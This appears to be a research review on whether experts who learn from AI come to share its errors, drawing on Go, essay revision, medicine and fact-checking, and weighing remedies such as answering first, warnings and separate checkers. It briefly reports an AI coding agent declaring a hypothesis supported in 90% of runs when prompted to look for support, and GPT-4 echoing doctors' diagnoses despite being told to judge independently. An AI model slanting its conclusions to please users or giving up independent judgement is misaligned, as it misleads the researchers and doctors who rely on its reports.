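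To find out whether experts' errors converge with an AI's at work, researchers would have to test the same people without the AI, both before it is introduced and months or years later. They would also need the AI's answers to the same cases, and a similar group of experts who had not used it, since people's judgement changes over time anyway. They could then separate convergence from a general loss of skill by comparing φ, and accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, between the two tests. None of the studies described here did all of this.

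One obstacle is the number of cases needed. Suppose the share of the AI's errors that people get right fell from 38% to 23%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, researchers would need about 150 of the AI's errors at each test, if each counts as an independent observation. That means about 3,000 randomly chosen cases per test if the AI errs on 5% of cases, and about 15,000 if it errs on 1%. Researchers could instead select cases that the AI is known to get wrong, as Alberdi and colleagues did with mammograms, but they would then have to estimate φ for ordinary work separately.

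The AI is also likely to change during such a study. An expert may pick up errors from one version and be working with another a year later. Comparing the expert's errors with only the new version's could miss those learned from the old one, so researchers would also need to keep the earlier version's answers.

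## What happens when a whole profession learns from the same AI?

Professional Go has nearly the long record that such a study would need. Players have written down their games move by move for centuries, and superhuman programs became available at a known time. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and in February 2017 players got Leela, the first program of this strength that they could run themselves. Professionals soon trained heavily with such programs but still play tournaments without them, so their tournament games show what they have learned from AI and can do alone.

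### Better moves and newer ones

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. It compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move that KataGo, a Go program, judged best in the same position. The smaller the difference, the better the player's move. By this measure, play improved little from 1950 to 2016 and then improved sharply.

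The moves also became more original. Every game reaches a first move that makes its sequence different from all earlier recorded games. Over the decades this move had tended to come later because more sequences were known, but after 2016 it came earlier. These new moves also got better. Before AI, they lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did, and afterwards the difference was only about 0.1 points.

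Shin and colleagues found several signs that players had done more than memorise the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, though players could have memorised some of those from another program. It rose among moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before. And it rose among replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

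Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) analysed 750,990 moves from 2015 to 2019 in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* to see where players improved. Before Leela's release, an average move left the player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points below what the program's best move would have given. Afterwards this gap shrank by about 30%. Players made fewer serious errors (moves that cut their chance of winning by ten points or more), and the worst mistake in a game reduced their chance of winning by four to seven fewer points than before. The improvement was greatest early in the game and among young players.

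*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) suggests that AI also changed how players handle the whole board. The paper measures how strongly the parts of a position depend on one another in games from 1980 to 2026. Since AI arrived, professionals have maintained more interdependent positions than earlier players did, and their positions are now nearly as interdependent as those of the strongest programs.

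### The same few patterns

As play improved, it also became more uniform in some respects. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied standard corner patterns, which they defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner of the board. For about 15 years before Leela, the four most popular patterns made up a steady 8–13% of those played. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. The sum of the squared shares of all patterns, another measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if players had once chosen evenly among 200 patterns and now chose evenly among 20.

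The best players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 67% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those played by the bottom tenth. The programs do not explain their moves, and Choi and colleagues suggest that top players are better at working out why a move is good and how to continue after it.

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) found a much smaller effect across 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Beheim measured the diversity of the first two moves, which largely determine the type of opening. It fell from a peak in the early 1980s to a low in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately when AI arrived. As diversity fell, many small communities of people who played one another gave way to a few very large ones. In large, well-connected communities, players may settle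 on the same moves before anyone has fully explored the alternatives.

Beheim calls the disruption from AI modest and short-lived. In 2018 the mix of openings changed unusually fast, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its earlier level. This measure compares each period only with the one before it, so it can return to normal while players keep using the new openings.

The two studies are compatible, because players can vary their first two moves and still play the same pattern in a corner. Beheim also found that one major family of openings branched into fewer continuations after AI arrived. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes that anyone who attributes convergence to AI must separate its effect from that of the internet and other channels through which players share information. For the corner patterns, the timing suggests that AI was the cause,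 since their concentration had been stable through most of the internet era and rose abruptly once players had Leela.

Play can become more novel and more uniform at the same time if most players abandon their various old patterns for the same new one. Their games then differ more from past games but resemble one another more. The most popular corner pattern of the AI era had hardly ever appeared before 2017, but soon made up 18.7% of all corner patterns played. A game with this pattern can still depart early from every recorded game, because the rest of the board is different.

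*AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (Michelle Kim, MIT Technology Review, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, opens the AI program KataGo every morning, looks at the move it recommends and tries to understand the reason for it. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that 37.5% of his moves matched the AI's, compared with an average of 28.5%. Professionals memorise the same openings, but the middle of the game has too many possible positions to memorise, so they have to rely on their own judgement. Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on these later stages.

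In chess, 60% of the experts surveyed for *Mixture of Masters* (2026) agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles less diverse, though this is an opinion and not a measurement of the players' games.

### Has anyone tested for shared errors?

Playing the same move as a program is a shared error only if the move is bad. Accurate judges often agree, so players who learn to find better moves will match a strong program more often even if they never copy it. Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves, most of them played before any superhuman program existed, and about 40% matched KataGo's choice. Beheim points out that programs which taught themselves without human games arrived at many of the openings that people had developed during the twentieth century.

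Convergence weakens human backups only if people also adopt the AI's mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested whether professional Go players now share the programs' misjudgements. The studies of move quality cannot show this because they use a program to rate the moves. If players have learned to misjudge a position just as KataGo does, their mistake counts as a good move and raises their score. Choi and colleagues found that better moves by this standard led to more wins, but the opponents had mostly trained with the same programs, so they might not have known how to exploit a shared mistake.

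Researchers could test this with records of past games. They could look for positions where a program chooses a bad move, using a much stronger program, or the same one with far more computing time, to identify the mistake. They could then check whether professionals played that move more often after 2017 than before. They would also need positions where the program was right, to measure how far players had moved towards its choices in general. The main difficulty is that the stronger program may have the same blind spot, as several programs did with rings of stones.

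The interviews in MIT Technology Review give some reason to expect shared errors. Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, says that learning from AI is more about developing a gut feeling than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, says that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves. Someone who has learned a move without the reason for it may not notice when the reason no longer applies. But studying a program for a long time may reveal its faults. Shin Jin-seo, who has trained on programs more advanced than AlphaGo, expects he could beat it by targeting its weaknesses.

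### Better experts, worse backups

Suppose learning from an AI halves an expert's error rate but makes the remaining errors overlap much more with the AI's. The AI's own error rate stays at 5%. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | Before learning from the AI | After learning from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's error rate | 20% | 10% |
| Error correlation with the AI (φ) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
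| Both wrong | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Share of the AI's errors the expert gets right | 45% | 12% |

Out of 10,000 cases, the AI gets 9,500 right. On those, learning from the AI cuts the expert's errors from about 1,726 to 558. On the 500 cases the AI gets wrong, the number the expert gets right falls from 226 to 58. The expert is now a better substitute when the AI is unavailable, but can catch only about a quarter as many of its errors as before.

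The expert and the AI would disagree on about 615 cases instead of 1,951, so the people settling disagreements would have less work. But they would have to examine nearly 11 disagreements to find one of the AI's errors, up from fewer than nine.

φ can rise even when the expert hasn't picked up errors from the AI. Suppose the expert improves only on cases that the AI gets right, and still answers correctly in 226 of the cases that it gets wrong. When the expert's overall error rate reaches 10%, φ has risen from 0.2 to 0.34, but the expert is as good a checker as before. At that error rate, a φ below 0.34 would mean that learning from the AI has made the expert a better checker, and a higher φ would mean a worse one.

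### A hundred experts who make the same mistakes

Experts who all learned from the same AI may have learned the same mistakes, so even in a large profession, they may be less likely to notice what their colleagues miss. Statisticians can calculate how many independent judges a group of similar judges is equivalent to.

Suppose n experts each estimate some quantity, and their errors have the same variance, σ². Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two experts. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of:

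σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent experts, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of experts | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

If the correlation ρ between experts' errors is only 0.1, a hundred experts are worth about nine independent ones. At 0.4 they are worth about two and a half, and hiring another 900 makes almost no difference. A group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent experts, because averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each person but leaves the ones everyone shares. If the experts learned those shared errors from the AI, a larger group's average comes closer to the AI's mistaken answer.

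The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates. Votes on yes-or-no questions follow a more complicated rule, but adding voters also stops helping when errors are correlated. One of the hundred experts could still be right, but finding that person among the dissenters could take many investigations.

Experts' errors can be correlated even without AI, since people who study the same textbooks make some of the same mistakes. Beheim's findings suggest that Go players were becoming more alike before AlphaGo. AI could make errors even more correlated if it replaces many different teachers with one. It could also reduce the correlation by correcting a mistake that everyone had learned from their textbooks.

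### Essays and research methods

In Go, a move can be right or wrong, but most studies of convergence outside games are about writing and ideas, where there is often no single right answer. These studies can show whether people's work becomes more alike, but not whether people make the same errors.

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, started with 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US electoral college. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini revise each essay with three separate prompts, one to improve it, one to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, and one to rewrite it in the model's own way. The model also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch. GPT-5 then scored all 6,875 essays on quality and five structural features.

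The average quality of the students' essays rose from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.7 on a six-point scale. The essays also became more alike in cohesion, meaning how well their parts connect, and the variance of these scores fell by 68–78%. After the simple request for improvements, cohesion scores rose from 2.1 to 4.1 out of five for the least cohesive third of the essays, but only from 3.5 to 4.1 for the most cohesive third.

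After two of the three kinds of revision, however, the essays differed more in how many viewpoints they considered and how well they combined them. The average score for viewpoints also rose, most when the prompt asked for counterarguments. The variance in depth of argument fell by about half with the two general prompts but rose by 89% with the one that asked for a stronger argument. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the way people use AI, rather than AI itself, determines whether their writing becomes more alike.

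These results are weak evidence of what students learn, because no student took part in the revisions or wrote anything afterwards without AI. GPT-5 may also give similar scores to text from a closely related model, which would exaggerate the uniformity. Two essays with the same score for cohesion can also make opposite arguments.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that using AI agents did not reduce the variety of research methods. They asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked through the task 20 times. Codex's methods were about as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code tried almost three times as many statistical models as Codex did. Most of the agents' estimates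 were close to the human ones.

The agents used diverse methods, but when they combined several survey questions into one overall measure of support for social policy, both got results that differed from the human teams' in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both agents tended to combine much the same questions, while the human teams made more varied choices.

The agents' conclusions were also easy to influence. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. Researchers who gave their agents the same slanted instructions could therefore all report the same wrong conclusion, even if the agents used many different methods. The study covered only agents working alone, so it does not show whether researchers who learn from such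 agents would keep their own variety of methods.

### When AI learns from people who learned from AI

People and AI systems could also become more alike because AI learns from people. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which language models learn from human writing and decisions, people who use the models change how they write and decide, and later models learn from those people.

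This differs from the better-known problem of *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose information about the original human data. Developers can reduce that problem by filtering out AI-generated text, keeping data from before AI or paying people to produce new material. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that these measures cannot make people's judgement independent again. A developer can verify that a person wrote every word of an essay without knowing which of its ideas the person got from an AI. Data from before AI preserves earlier human judgement but cannot cover new questions.

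They acknowledge that researchers have not yet studied the complete loop, and that it need not make everyone think alike. People may use different models, ask different questions or distrust the answers. AI can also suggest alternatives people would not have considered, so in some settings it may make their decisions more varied.

The loop should be weakest where AI does not learn from human judgement. KataGo learned mainly from games against itself, so professionals who adopt its mistakes do not pass them on to its successors through their own games. In medicine, the loop is stronger if developers train the next model on radiologists' reports than if they train it on biopsies and later diagnoses, because the reports can contain errors that radiologists picked up from the last model. For tasks such as marking essays, developers can train only on people's opinions, and no later result will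 show which of those opinions are errors learned from an earlier AI.

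## Can human independence be preserved, and what does it cost?

Shi and colleagues conclude from their experiments that any method of overseeing AI must preserve the corrections people would make on their own. The most direct way to do this is to have experts record an answer before they see the AI's. Radiologists call this second-reader mode. They read a scan alone, then again with the AI's findings. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, many approved AI products work this way, although showing the AI's findings during the first reading is faster.

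### Answering first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. 199 people recruited online were asked to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. A simulated AI suggested an answer, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

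On the meals the AI got wrong, people working without it were right 49% of the time. Those who saw its suggestion immediately were right 8% of the time, and those who faced one of the three hurdles were right 27% of the time. The hurdles recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing the AI's advice. Results for the three hurdles did not differ significantly, so answering first may help no more than a short wait. People also found these versions more complex, and they tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the system less. If a workplace lets its staff choose the version they prefer, they may choose the least safe one.

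Such hurdles do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three hurdles failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

These results all concern the answers people give after seeing the AI's, but the answers they record beforehand may be more useful. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judge whether the probability of guilt was low, medium or high. In the third case, the AI's verdict contradicted the statements. Of the 74 people who judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66% were right at first, but 43% were still right afterwards. Of the people who saw the verdict first, 34% were right when they confirmed or changed it. The difference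 between 43% and 34% could be due to chance.

The AI's mistake mostly made people unsure, and few adopted its wrong verdict outright. Of those who had judged before seeing the AI's verdict, 10 ended up agreeing with it, while 32 chose "medium". An organisation that wants an independent check should therefore store each person's first answer where nobody can change it, and compare that answer with the AI's.

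People sometimes keep their own opinion if they form it before seeing the AI's. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews had much less influence on people who had already read the reviews, and often did not change their opinion at all.

Answering before consulting the AI takes longer, and it may lead people to make less use of good advice. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 US doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The overall difference could be due to chance, but the doctors who used the AI from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took about a minute longer per case,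 or a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions. Everett and colleagues did not report separate scores for cases the AI got wrong, so their trial is better evidence of the drawbacks of answering first than of its benefits.

The study also found that the AI can lose its independence. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. Even so, in a sample of these cases, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctors' answers. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to make sure that neither the doctor nor the AI sees the other's answer before giving their own.

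### Evidence without a verdict

An organisation could hide only the AI's conclusion and show people the rest of its output. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this with fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini that skilled raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web for each sentence, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual people recruited online were right on 75.1%.

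The AI was much less reliable when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether parts of the AI's work would help people with these difficult sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 people each. People who saw nothing from the AI correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences it got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. People who saw search results and quotations but no verdict scored 79.3% and 64.0%. The increase from 61.5% to 64.0% could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the evidence did harm. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better where the AI was right (86%), but significantly worse than unaided people where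 it was wrong.

When people who had seen only the evidence voted on the difficult sentences, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which still left about 168 mistakes. The published figures imply that about 125 of these were on sentences where the AI was confident. No person checked those sentences, so showing people evidence could not have prevented the mistakes.

The benefit also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than working alone. Jain and colleagues conclude that organisations must keep adapting the help they give as people's skills change.

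This remedy is also limited because the AI chooses the evidence. If the AI misses an important source, a person who reads only its selection will miss it too. The remedy helps people judge evidence independently, but they still rely on the AI to find it.

### Warnings

Warning people about the AI's errors takes less effort than either of these changes. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in the three experiments of their 2026 paper, using the invented disease described earlier. The AI was again wrong on every sample of one kind. In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its reliability. In the other two, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people made errors on the kind of sample the AI got wrong. For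 the second experiment, the figures are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What people were told | Errors with the AI | Errors alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about reliability | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
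| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, warned participants followed the AI's mistakes less often. In the third, the same general warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and people who had the AI made about eight times as many of these errors as people who never had it.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still reduced the bias that remained after the AI was turned off. Unwarned participants then made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, and the warned group's error rate was still more than twice that of people who had never used the AI. The experiments suggest that a warning helps, but not that it is enough.

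The warnings did not seem to have serious side effects. In the first experiment, participants who knew about the errors were no worse at classifying the samples the AI got right. None of the warnings specified which samples to distrust. An organisation that knows where its AI tends to fail could give more specific warnings, although people might then pay less attention to failures nobody has discovered yet.

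### Practice without the AI

None of these remedies helps if experts have lost the skill to judge a case alone. Aviation has long faced this problem. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, examines how prolonged use of automation affects pilots. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that pilots had become less proficient at some cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, while other skills remained relatively intact. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots making a manual approach, concludes that automation erodes fine motor skills too. The cognitive decline is more worrying for experts who check an AI, because their work is mostly cognitive.

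Aviation has responded by making manual flying part of pilots' training. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recommends procedures and training for both manual flying and managing automated systems.

How often people need to practise depends on the skill. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a review, reports that doctors' and nurses' skills in defibrillation and keeping a patient's airway open decline four to six months after training. Skills in keyhole surgery decline after six to eight months, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. But most studies of skill loss tested novices or recent graduates.

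Practice prevents some of this loss. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, people who kept practising keyhole surgery at home maintained or improved their skills. Those who stopped got clearly worse, even though most of them broke the rules by warming up just before the tests.

No one knows how much practice a radiologist needs to keep noticing what an AI misses, and working without the AI may not be enough. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, yet in those examinations they found growths in a smaller share of patients than before. If that fall was a real loss of skill or attention, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Vicente and Matute's participants also kept making the AI's errors when they worked alone with no one to correct them.

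Practice would probably work better if experts used past cases with known outcomes, including some that the AI gets wrong, and learned the right answer after each one. No current patient would have to go without AI, so the main drawback would be the time experts spend practicing.

### Experts who work apart

A more drastic remedy is to keep a few experts who train and work entirely without AI, so that they cannot learn its mistakes directly. This is meant to prevent the loss shown in the invented example, where an expert could catch 45% of an AI's errors before learning from it and only 12% afterward.

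*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* similarly recommends that surgeons maintain the ability to work without AI and that hospitals assess this ability periodically. But the recommendation covers surgeons in general, not a separate group. None of the studies described here followed experts who had trained and worked apart from AI for years, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

Some of the AI's influence would reach these experts anyway. A Go player who never opened KataGo would still face opponents who play its moves, and a radiologist would still discuss cases with colleagues who use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* shows that even careful separation can fail in practice. Radiologists in that study could choose whether to read each mammogram with AI software, but their case list already showed which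 ones the AI had classified as normal. Some read all of those with the AI software, then switched to other software for the rest, so they knew that the AI had not classified their "unaided" cases as normal.

A separate group of experts would not have to be large, because adding more experts soon helps little when their errors are correlated. A small group could not take over all the work during an outage. Experts who use AI every day could, if they had kept their skills, because people covering an outage do not need to make different mistakes from the AI.

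Finding people for the group might be difficult. After the trial by Everett and colleagues, 99% of the doctors said they were open to using AI for complex reasoning, although volunteers for such a trial are probably keener on AI than most doctors.

### Testing the backup

Whichever remedy an organisation chooses, it needs to test whether its experts can still catch the AI's errors. It can give them cases with known outcomes, hide the AI's answers and record theirs. It should then track over time both their average accuracy and their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. In the full dataset used by Xu and colleagues, experts' accuracy on those cases was about 29%.

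If both figures fall, the experts probably need more practice. If accuracy falls only where the AI fails, general practice is unlikely to help. The organisation should instead train its experts on the AI's known errors, or find checkers who have had less contact with the AI.

Measuring the second figure precisely requires a large sample of AI errors. If experts are right on 38% of 150 cases that the AI got wrong, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. With 30 such cases, it is about 17 points. Small clinics would therefore have to pool their results or build up a collection of past errors.

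The reference answers also have to come from a source other than the experts being tested. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, partly based its reference answers on the readers' own initial labels, which can make the readers look more accurate than they are. A biopsy or later diagnosis is a safer standard, though it may take years to arrive.

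Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a similar test for people who check factual claims. Some practise with an AI and others without one. One or two weeks later, all of them judge new claims without AI. Because the claims are new, people cannot answer from memory, and the delay helps separate lasting changes from brief ones. Trattner also warns that a statistically insignificant difference does not prove that nothing has changed. An organisation should decide in advance how large a fall would matter, then test enough cases to rule out a fall of that size.

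### Treating patients and checking the AI

A doctor who works without AI in order to stay independent may harm patients today to guard against rare failures that might never happen. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored seven points higher after consulting the AI than before. In the Stockholm screening trial, two radiologists with an AI found 19 more cancers among 55,581 women than the two radiologists alone.

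The numbers support this objection for ordinary care. In the earlier example, the AI errs on 5% of cases and the expert on 10%, so out of 10,000 patients, an expert working alone would get 1,000 wrong and the AI 500. Even if independent experts were better at catching the AI's errors, it would make little sense to have them treat patients without the AI.

A hospital can avoid most of this harm by giving the two jobs to different people. The expert who treats the patient uses the AI freely. A second expert judges the same case without seeing the AI's answer, and someone investigates if the second expert and the AI disagree. In the example, they would disagree on about 880 of the 10,000 cases, and the second expert would be right in about 190 of those. If the investigations always found the right answer, 310 errors would remain instead of 500. No patient would go without AI, but the hospital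 would pay for 10,000 extra judgements and 880 investigations.

Human checkers may not always need to be kept from seeing the AI's answer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when that reading came from an AI as when it came from a person. Radiologists may therefore be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. But the study did not compare these second readers with ones who saw no first reading, and final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%).

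Separating the jobs works less well when the treating doctor knows something important that isn't in the records. A checker who sees only the scan has much the same evidence as the AI, so the doctor who examines the patient is most likely to notice what the AI cannot detect. That doctor could record a first impression before opening the AI's answer. This would take about a minute per case if Everett and colleagues' results apply, but it might not be possible in an emergency.

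A separate check can also come too late. During a colonoscopy, the doctor must notice a growth while the camera is inside the patient. Another expert could review the recording afterwards, but the patient might then need a second procedure.

In specialties with few experts, time spent checking cases leaves less time for treating patients, who may then be harmed by longer waits instead of by the lack of AI. Checking only a sample of cases takes less time but finds rare faults slowly. Suppose an AI has a fault that affects one case in 1,000, and experts check 5% of 100,000 cases. They would see about five of the 100 affected cases and, if they judged 38% of those correctly, notice about two.
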